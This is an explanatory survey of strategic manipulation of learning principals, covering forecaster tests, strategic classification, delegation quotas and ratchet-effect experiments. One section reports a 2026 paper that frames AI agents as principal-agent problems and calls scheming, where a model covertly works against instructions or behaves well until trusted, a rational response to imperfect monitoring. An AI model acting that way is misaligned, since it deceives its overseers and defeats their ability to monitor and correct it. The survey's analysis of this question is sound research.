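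The guarantee covers only experts who look one round ahead. Freeman and colleagues give a counterexample with two experts, in which the first thinks the event has a 70% chance in round one and a 60% chance in round two. He expects to beat his rival in the second round, and he gains the most from doing so if their shares are still nearly equal, so he moves his first-round forecast towards 50% to avoid a large swing. With a learning rate of 0.5, his best report is about 69.4%, which raises his expected share by only about four millionths. Nobody had shown whether the incentive is much larger in other cases, but Freeman and colleagues think the algorithm is probably a good practical choice even for forward-looking experts.

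### Prizes at the end

Looking ahead matters far more if the principal rewards only the expert with the best final record. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single event whose true probability is 50%. One forecaster says 50%, another 90% and a third 10%. The first is by far the best but can't win, because one of the others will always score better. She could win half the time by forecasting 0% or 100% instead. The winner of a 2017 Kaggle competition to predict basketball results admitted to distorting his forecasts.

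Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed awarding one point per event by lottery. An expert's chance of winning the point rises linearly with his score relative to the others' scores, and whoever collects the most points wins the prize. If the scoring rule is proper, an honest forecast maximizes his chance of winning each point and minimizes his rivals' chances. Honesty is therefore his best strategy however far ahead he looks, provided he believes the events are independent.

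However, the lotteries waste information. Suppose one perfect forecaster competes with 99 who are always completely wrong. He has only a 2% chance of winning each point, and each of the others has almost a 1% chance, so the principal needs many events before luck stops mattering.

Frongillo and colleagues found that the principal does not need the lotteries if she responds only slightly to each forecast. They study a standard family of learning algorithms in which a small change in one forecast changes the chances of selection only slightly, and almost in proportion to the expert's score. Any report far from an expert's belief is then worse for him than some other report, whatever the other experts do. In the example of the lone dissenter, lowering the principal's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 reduces his best report from 66% to about 50.2%. For experts who value being chosen in any future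 rounds, the principal's regret against their true beliefs is of order $\sqrt T$.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) achieves exact honesty with sublinear regret. Before each choice, the principal holds a fresh lottery for every past event. In each lottery she picks one expert at random and gives him a penalty point with a probability that rises with his loss on that event. She then follows the expert with the fewest points. With $K$ experts and $T$ rounds, her regret is of order $\sqrt{TK}\log T$. Ignoring constants and the logarithm of $T$, that is about 32,000 for 1,000 experts and a million rounds, compared with 2,600 for an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that exact honesty makes the $\sqrt{TK}$ unavoidable.

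These guarantees hold even if the experts are patient, whereas a seller can't keep her regret sublinear against a buyer who doesn't discount the future. This is because the principal can check forecasts against the weather, which the expert can't alter, while a seller never learns what the good was worth to the buyer. The guarantees do assume that the expert wants only to be chosen. A forecaster who owns an umbrella shop may forecast rain to sell more umbrellas today, even if it means losing some influence tomorrow.

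### Telling an expert from a pretender

Ranking experts is of little use if there is only one or if they are all frauds. The principal may then want a test of whether a forecaster knows anything.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) begins with a simple test, in which the forecaster's average forecast has to match how often it rained. Someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass it. He says 50% on the first day. From then on, he says 100% whenever his past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals differ by exactly one half at the end of every day, so after 100 days his average forecast is off by half a percentage point, whatever the weather did.

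A stricter test is whether the forecasts are calibrated. It should have rained on about 30% of the days when the forecaster said 30%, and similarly for every other forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test too, if he chooses his forecasts partly at random.

The problem isn't limited to calibration. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered any test that passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, and proved that a pretender can produce forecasts that pass it on every possible sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni allow the test to examine more than the forecasts he actually made. They require two things of it:

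- Whatever process generates the data, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.
- If the test fails a forecaster at some date, it does so only because of outcomes and predictions up to that date.

For every such test, however much data it uses, a pretender who knows how the test works has a randomized strategy that passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon-\delta$, where $\delta$ can be as small as he likes.

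The proof imagines a zero-sum game between the forecaster and Nature.

1. Nature chooses the sequence of outcomes, perhaps at random. The forecaster chooses his predictions. He gets 1 if he passes and 0 if he fails.
2. Suppose he knew the odds Nature was using. He could announce them and would then be a true expert, so he would pass with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.
3. By the minimax theorem, he can do almost as well in this game without knowing Nature's strategy, by randomising suitably. The theorem needs some technical conditions, which Olszewski and Sandroni satisfy by letting him use only finitely many different forecasts each day.
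4. The resulting strategy works against every sequence of outcomes, and to find it he needs to know only the test.

Because the test must pass a true expert with high probability, a pretender can pass it too. Fines don't deter him. Suppose the principal pays 101 dollars for forecasts and fines a forecaster 2,000 dollars for failing the test. A true expert fails at most 5% of the time, so he expects to lose at most 100 dollars in fines and accepts. A pretender can keep his chance of failure to 5.05%, so even in the worst case he expects to break even.

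*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) extended the result to tests that give a verdict only after an infinite record, as long as the forecaster predicts one period at a time and the test belongs to a very broad mathematical class (the Borel functions). The proof shows that the pretender's strategy exists but not how to compute it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra have studied whether limits on computation could protect the tester.

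### Ways round the result

Instead of asking only for daily forecasts, the tester can require the forecaster to hand over his entire theory at the start, including statements such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after". The tester can then reject the theory partly because of what it predicts for situations that haven't arisen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found a test of this kind that a pretender can't expect to pass, and Olszewski and Sandroni constructed another in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). But many honest forecasters have no such theory. For example, a meteorologist may know tomorrow's odds only after seeing today's charts.

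Secrecy can also help, because the pretender needs to know the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will pick each possible test. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single random strategy works against all tests of the kind they study. Ruling out some theories in advance helps only in some cases. For example, the pretender can still pass if everyone knows that the daily chance of rain is between 20% and 60%.

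The principal may not need to know who is an expert. Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, suppose that she uses the forecasts to make decisions and can pay for them. Their contract lets the forecaster choose a grace period. After it ends, she dismisses him permanently as soon as her average payoff, net of his pay, falls below what she would have earned without him. Otherwise she pays him what he could have earned elsewhere plus a small bonus that rises with her payoff. If neither side discounts the future, she does almost as well with an informed forecaster as if he were honest, and almost as well with an ignorant one as she would have without him. With discounting, this is possible only in the limit as discounting vanishes, and only if she can stop using the forecaster and call him back later.

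This is more like weighting experts than testing them. An uninformed forecaster who says only 0% or 100% to keep his average forecast right will pass the simple test, but anyone who relies on him to decide whether to carry an umbrella will soon notice that his forecasts are poor.

### Applicants who respond to a rule

In the forecasting problems, the agent distorts what he says about the world, whereas in strategic classification he spends resources to change his own features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which the principal publishes her rule first and wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

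Suppose a university wants to admit applicants whose true ability is at least 60 points. Coaching raises test scores without raising ability, and each applicant is willing to pay for up to 10 points of coaching to get a place. If the pass mark is 60, everyone with an ability of at least 50 gets in. If the university raises the mark to 70, it admits exactly the applicants it wants, but those with abilities between 60 and 70 have to pay for coaching even though they are qualified. If rich applicants can afford 20 points of coaching and poor ones can't afford any, no single pass mark classifies both groups correctly.

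For a class of cost functions that includes the simple case with equal costs, Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms that come as close as desired to the smallest possible error. The general problem is much harder. They proved it NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find even a local optimum, a rule that small changes can't improve, unless P = PLS. (PLS is a class of problems that step-by-step improvement eventually solves, though perhaps very slowly.)

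In the model, the principal leads because she publishes her rule and the applicants respond immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) argues that the order depends on how fast each side adapts. If the principal rarely revises her rule, the agents have time to settle into a best response before the next revision, so she leads. If she revises it every day while the agents change their habits once a year, they lead because she is always responding to them.

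In the university example, suppose one school coaches all the applicants, adding the same number of points to every score. The school wants as many of them admitted as possible, but each point costs something to teach. If the university fixes its pass mark for ten years, it has to choose 70, and the school will teach the 10 extra points every year. Now suppose the university adjusts the mark as soon as it notices that its students are weaker than expected, while the school revises its syllabus only occasionally. Each point of coaching then raises the pass mark by a point and gets no additional applicants in. The school does best to stop coaching, and the mark settles at 60. The university admits the same people in both cases, but in the second nobody pays for coaching.

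Without foreseeing any of this, the school can try a syllabus for a few years, see how many applicants get in after the university has reacted, and then try another. Slow trial and error can give an agent the same advantage that a forward-looking agent gets by planning.

Following isn't always good for the principal. In Conitzer's two-by-two table, she can earn nearly 2.5 by leading but earns only 1 if the agent leads, because he commits to Left and she replies with Up. But *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* finds that in some standard learning problems both sides can gain when the agents lead, and that a principal who can choose how often to update can bring about either order. So the advice to react slowly, which Haghtalab and colleagues applied to repeated classification, applies only if she wants to lead.

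### Quotas instead of payment

Sometimes the principal lets the agent decide, although she knows that his preferences differ from hers. Consider a head office that can't judge a department's project proposals. Each proposal is good or bad with equal probability. Funding a good one earns the head office 1, and funding a bad one loses it 1. The department head can tell them apart, but he gains 3 from a good project and 1 from a bad one, so he wants them all funded. If the head office asks him about one proposal, he will call it good either way, so the head office learns nothing. It averages 0 per proposal whether it funds everything or nothing.

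Now the principal gives the agent ten proposals at once and tells him to fund exactly five. He can't gain by exaggerating, because the total is fixed. He prefers good proposals to bad ones, so he funds as many good ones as he can. She loses only when the number of good proposals isn't exactly five. If seven are good, two go unfunded, and if three are good, he funds two bad ones. Her average loss is about 1.2.

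| Proposals, half to be funded | What she would earn if she could judge them herself | What she earns with the quota | Shortfall per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 50 | 46 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,960 | 0.004 |

Her regret after $n$ proposals is about $0.4\sqrt n$, and she has paid him nothing. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a general version in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). They link many independent copies of a decision and require each agent's reports to match the known frequencies of the types. As the number of copies grows, the agents end up nearly as well off as they would be if everyone told the truth.

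The head office doesn't need to know how biased the department head is, because he makes the same choices whether his gains are 3 and 1, or 100 and 99, or he shares the head office's preferences exactly. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies this case, where the principal doesn't know the agent's preferences and judges each scheme by how it does against the worst type of agent she might face. It shows that, under suitable conditions, the best schemes make every type of agent behave as though he shared the principal's preferences. These schemes can be as simple as a quota or a ranking. For example, a school that suspects its teachers of generous marking can fix how many of each grade a teacher gives and let the teacher decide which students get them.

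This depends on the agent agreeing with her about which projects are better. If the bad proposals come from his friends and he prefers them, he will use the quota to fund them, and she would do better to fund nothing.

If the proposals arrive one at a time, the result also depends on how far ahead the department head looks. A myopic one funds the first five, good or bad, and the head office earns 0 on average. A patient one saves his slots for good projects and funds bad ones only when there are as many slots left as proposals. The head office then averages 3.8, the same as when he sees all ten proposals together. So a quota works for sequential decisions because of the department head's foresight, though foresight also lets a buyer mislead a seller.

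The principal also has to know how often good proposals occur. If 70% are good and she funds half, she makes the wrong decision on a fifth of all proposals, so her regret grows linearly with their number. She can't correct the quota by asking the agent, since he would always say it was too small. If she raised it whenever he called more proposals good, he would call more of them good. She needs evidence that he doesn't control, such as how the funded projects turn out.

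### Teams of AI agents

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply principal-agent theory to systems in which a language model or a person divides a task among other models. The supervisor can't easily check everything these models have seen and done, and their goals may differ from the supervisor's. Rauba and colleagues conclude that scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the principal's, is "a rational response to imperfect monitoring". They class a model that secretly works against its instructions as a case of hidden action, like a worker who shirks unseen, and one that behaves well until it has gained trust as a case of hidden type, like the seller of a bad used car. The comparison is plausible, but they don't prove it. Their only worked model concerns an employee in a gold mine, and they don't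 derive scheming as the equilibrium of a game between AI agents. They justify assuming that the models maximise something by noting that developers train them to optimise an objective, but their argument also requires the models' goals to differ from the ones they were given. They concede that it isn't clear what a contract with a language model would be, and they leave open which audits, rewards or reputation systems would work.

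## Evidence on whether people and firms behave strategically

Workers have long described deliberately limiting their output. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes an employee of a large American tyre plant from Stanley Mathewson's 1931 book. The plant paid by the piece, and when workers in one department raised their earnings to 12 dollars a day, the company immediately cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would pay at most 7 dollars a day for the job, and took care not to earn more.

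Such accounts can't show how much output a company loses this way, because nobody knows how much the workers could have produced. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning each participant an ability or measuring it.

### Learning to hold back

An early laboratory test found little sign of foresight. In Chaudhuri (1997), *The Ratchet Principle in a Principal Agent Game with Unknown Costs*, the principal sets an output quota at the start of each of two periods. The agent's costs are high or low with equal probability, and the principal can use the agent's first-period output to set the second quota. An agent with low costs should therefore hide them. Very often agents revealed their costs anyway, and principals frequently failed to use the information. Charness and colleagues suspect that the game was too complicated and its description too abstract. But perhaps the agents were less naive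 than they seemed, since principals seldom raised the quota.

For *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) recruited Chinese students and Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their own jobs. Their game included only the two most important decisions, the firm's output in the first period and the planner's terms for the second. Participants playing productive firms learned only gradually to hold back output, and some never did. When the experimenters multiplied the payments by five, significantly more participants played strategically from the start. Managers also played more strategically when the instructions referred to planners and managers instead of using neutral terms, presumably because this reminded them of relevant experience. The wording made little difference to students.

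Charness and colleagues simplified the game further, for 159 students from French engineering and business schools. A firm owns a food stand on a campus and rents it to a worker for one week, then for two more. The worker keeps whatever he earns above the rent. One worker in three is talented, and the firm can't tell which. A computer played the untalented workers. In the first week the rent is always low, and a talented worker gains 35 if he produces a lot and 22.5 if he produces little. The firm sees his output and sets the rent for the next two weeks, when he can gain 70 if the rent stays low and 34 if it goes up. If the firm raises the rent only after high output, as expected, he gains 69 in total by showing his talent and 92.5 by hiding it.

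Talented workers chose high output 93% of the time in practice rounds that ended after the first week, but only 38% of the time once the game continued. The 38% is an average over 14 workers who behaved very differently. Nine rarely chose high output, and did so mostly in the early rounds. Four always chose it, and one seemed to choose almost at random.

The firms did punish talent, raising the rent after 92% of high outputs and 12% of low ones. At those rates, hiding talent was worth about 16.5 units a round, or 16.5 euro cents. Most of these students were therefore willing to plan one step ahead for very little money, though a persistent minority were not.

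### When the worker can leave

The same experiment had two other versions. In one, two firms competed for each worker, and in the other, each firm could choose between two workers.

| Version | High output when the game ends after one stage | High output in the first of two stages | Firms that raise the rent after high output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one worker | 93% | 38% | 92% |
| Two firms per worker | 96% | 100% | 30% |
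| Two workers per firm | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect in both cases, but for different reasons. With two firms, a worker who had shown his talent could move if his firm raised the rent, and 51 of the 54 workers who faced such an increase did. Most firms foresaw this and didn't raise the rent. With two workers, firms still raised the rent after high output, but a worker who hid his talent couldn't count on keeping the job long enough to benefit. Firms offered the next contract to the other worker 37% of the time after low output, compared with 9% after high output.

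So the talented workers in these versions may have looked just as far ahead as those who had only one firm to work for, but they had less to gain by hiding their talent.

### Workers who share a rate

Employers often set one piece rate for a whole group. A worker who holds back to protect the rate gives up his own pay, while the whole group shares the benefit. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) examined how much this matters by paying students at Texas Tech University to stuff envelopes for the alumni association.

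The students worked for two periods of ten minutes. One group earned 20 cents per envelope throughout, so they had no reason to hold back, and their output serves as a baseline for what such students could do. For the others, the rate in the second period would fall to 10 cents if they produced too much in the first. In one version, the rate fell for anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes. In another, it fell for all seven people in a session if at least four of them exceeded 29. A third version added a private three-minute discussion before work began.

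| Version | Students | Average output in the first period | Completed 29 or fewer | Completed exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Rate depends on own output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Rate depends on the group | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Rate depends on the group, after a discussion | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

The cluster at 28 and 29 envelopes is hard to explain except as deliberate restraint. A student able to stuff 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working at full speed in both, and $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first. When the rate depended on the group's output, most students left it to others to hold back, and output was statistically indistinguishable from output under the fixed rate.

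Discussion brought the ratchet effect back, although nobody could enforce an agreement or see what the others were doing. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because people who have just talked together don't make independent choices. If we compare whole sessions instead of individuals, the difference from the fixed rate is significant for median output but not quite for average output. Cardella and Depew acknowledge that the four-out-of-seven rule may also have made coordination unusually easy.

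Under the fixed rate, average output rose from 34.6 envelopes to 44.7 in the second period as people found faster methods. Those who held back were less productive later, probably because they had practised less, so the employer lost output then too.

This experiment tests only part of the theory. The experimenters announced the threshold in advance, so nobody had to guess how an employer would use the information.

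### Tree planters

*Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (Bellemare and Shearer, 2014) tested for the ratchet effect among workers who didn't know they were in an experiment. A tree-planting firm normally inspects each block of land, sets a rate per tree according to how steep and rocky the block is, and keeps that rate until the workers finish the block. For the experiment, the manager told workers he hadn't had time to inspect two new blocks. He said planting would start at 16 cents a tree, the rate for a similar block they had recently planted. If their average output over the first two or three days was lower than on that earlier block, he would raise the rate, including for trees already planted. In fact, he had chosen the new blocks because their conditions were the same as the earlier block's.

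On the larger block, where eight planters expected to work for ten days, weather-adjusted output fell by 571 trees a day, or 31% of the 1,821 trees a day they had averaged on the comparison block. (Bellemare and Shearer also report 40%, which divides the drop by the constant in their regression instead of by average output.) On the smaller block, where 15 planters expected to stay for only five days, the adjusted drop was 265 trees a day, or about 15%. This fits the theory, since a higher rate is worth less to people who will soon move on.

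The manager later raised the rate to 20 cents. A planter who planted 1,250 trees a day for three days and then 1,821 a day for the remaining seven would have earned about 390 dollars more than by working normally at the old rate. The planters didn't know in advance how large the increase would be. They didn't return to full speed on the larger block afterwards, possibly because a sudden recovery would have shown the manager that they had misled him.

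Each planter's output counted for only an eighth or a fifteenth of the average, so each had at least as strong an incentive as the envelope stuffers to let others do the holding back. But the planters knew one another and could talk after work. On the smaller block, nearly all of the drop came on the second day, which suggests they needed an evening to agree. The smaller crew on the larger block was already holding back on the first day.

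The result for the larger block is much more convincing than the one for the smaller block. Output on the larger block fell by 576 trees a day even before any adjustment. On the smaller block, the unadjusted drop was only 102 trees a day and was not statistically significant. The larger, adjusted estimate for that block depends on correcting for temperature and rain with just eight days of data.

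Field evidence is mixed. In 1999, Allen and Lueck looked for the ratchet effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers and, according to Cardella and Depew, found little evidence of it. Allen and Lueck's test assumed that landowners' choice between new and existing tenants was unrelated to how the tenants would perform, which may have hidden an effect.

### Schools with different horizons

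An agent who holds back to keep future targets low should do so less as the end of the relationship approaches. Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this prediction to study schools in North Carolina. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid all staff at a school a bonus if its pupils' average test scores beat a target based on the same pupils' earlier scores. A school that did very well with its fifth-graders would therefore face a higher target for them in sixth grade, but only if they were still at the school. Some schools end at fifth grade, and others continue to eighth.

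Macartney compared 849 schools of the shorter kind with 97 of the longer kind, using data from 1994 to 2005. After the reform, scores rose by the following amounts, in points on the state's scale, adjusted for pupil, school and teacher characteristics.

| | Fourth grade | Fifth grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools ending at fifth grade | 7.5 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Schools ending at eighth grade | 7.1 | 7.3 | 0.2 |

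Fifth-graders improved most in the schools they were about to leave. The gap between the two differences is about one point, which Macartney estimates at 4.7 to 5.9% of the standard deviation of fifth-grade scores. For comparison, other studies attribute 8 to 15% of a standard deviation to differences between teachers. A comparison with schools that end at sixth grade gave similar results. More than half of the effect appears to come from effort, and the rest from head teachers moving their better teachers between grades.

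The two kinds of school also differed in location, with 94% of the longer schools in small towns and rural areas before the reform, compared with 46% of the shorter ones. Macartney compares grades within each kind of school, which removes any difference that affects fourth and fifth grade equally. A change that affected only fifth grade, and only in one kind of school, could still bias his results. In his model, the head teacher does the planning and directs the staff, so the foresight may belong to one person in each school.

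### A manipulated baseline

Firms have also made an effort to mislead a principal who learns. New England's electricity grid operator used to pay factories to draw less power when demand was high. It measured the saving against a baseline, an estimate of how much each factory would otherwise have drawn, based on a few days of past use.

Suppose a paper mill needs 30 megawatts and usually generates 20 itself, so it draws 10 from the grid. If it turns its generators down to 15 while the grid operator is measuring its baseline, the baseline is set at 15 instead of 10. The mill then goes back to generating 20 and is paid for saving 5 megawatts, although it draws the same 10 as usual.

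The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US electricity markets, accused two mills in Maine of doing this. In August 2013, FERC found that Lincoln Paper and Tissue had set a false baseline and collected money for reductions it neither intended nor made. FERC then went to court over the penalty. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted a $5 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Paper Mill Settles 8-Year-Old U.S. Electricity Probe* (2016) reports that Lincoln also agreed to give up $379,016 in revenue.

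Rumford Paper had settled in March 2013, also without admitting or denying liability, according to the Press Herald. FERC's enforcement staff had concluded that the company committed fraud. Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013) lists a $10 million penalty and the return of $2,836,419 in profits. Because the company was bankrupt, the staff accepted $3,036,419 in all, only $200,000 more than the profits.

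The staff alleged that Rumford inflated its baseline by cutting its own generation during the measurement period, then offered reductions every day at the lowest permitted price. FERC describes these daily offers as a way to freeze the inflated baseline. The operator had the same weakness as a principal who explores for a few rounds and then commits, because a brief deception gave Rumford a lasting benefit. The staff also alleged that an outside energy consultant proposed the scheme. If so, a firm may be able to hire someone to show it how to exploit a learning rule.

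The cases don't show how common such behaviour was, because they cover only firms that the regulator pursued. The conduct also differs from a buyer's refusal of a high price, which is legal. FERC treated Lincoln's daily offers as fraudulent because they implied that the mill was willing to cut consumption when it wasn't.

### Higher targets that are easier to meet

Companies commonly raise a manager's target after a good year. In *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) argue that this practice need not give managers a reason to hold back. They use a dynamic model to show that earlier tests can detect such holding back, known as the ratchet effect, where there is none.

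A company can raise an employee's target without punishing him for doing well. Suppose a sales manager has a target of 100, which he can only just reach with hard work. During the year he wins some loyal customers and sells 120, and he can expect to sell 120 again with the same effort. If the company then raises his target to 110, the target has gone up by less than his expected sales have. He is better off for having done well, so he had no reason to hold back.

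Matějka and colleagues look at how difficult managers find their targets, not only at the targets themselves. If the ratchet effect punishes good performance, managers should find their targets harder to reach after a good year. In nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, companies raised targets after good results, but managers found the new targets easier to reach. The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term promises were more credible. Matějka and colleagues conclude that the ratchet effect did not undermine these managers' incentives.

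The measure relies on managers' own impressions, and someone who has just had a good year may feel more confident. But if the finding is right, these companies avoided the Soviet planners' mistake by letting successful managers keep part of what they gained. North Carolina's schools couldn't expect the same leniency because a formula set their targets.

### What makes agents look ahead

An agent has to notice that his behaviour affects his later terms before he can manipulate a principal. The tyre builders learned this from a pay cut, and the participants in Cooper and colleagues' experiment learned it over many rounds. The envelope stuffers held back from the first period because the instructions told them exactly what would happen if they didn't. This is a problem for pricing models in which the seller announces her learning policy. The announcement helps make her commitment credible, but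 it also lets the buyer exploit the policy without first having to discover how it works.

Higher stakes make agents more attentive, though small stakes are often enough when the rule is simple. Dogan and colleagues doubted that most agents are sophisticated enough to exploit a principal fully, but these experiments suggest that partial exploitation requires very little sophistication. A worker only needs to see that producing less now will bring better terms later.

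An agent who has noticed that the principal learns from his behavior will hold back only if he expects to gain from it. The gain is smaller if another employer is willing to hire him. It is also smaller if his rate depends on many colleagues, unless they can agree to hold back together. An agent may therefore answer honestly even if he is not myopic. Chaudhuri's principals often did not use informative answers, and the managers in the surveys found their targets easier after doing well. If the principals in either case had used what they learned more aggressively, the agents might have been less open.

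These findings are hard to extend to advertisers. Advertisers rarely know the exchange's rule for setting reserve prices, so they may not see any link between today's bid and tomorrow's price. But a large advertiser has a lot of money at stake, plenty of experience, and the means to run its own experiments on the exchange.
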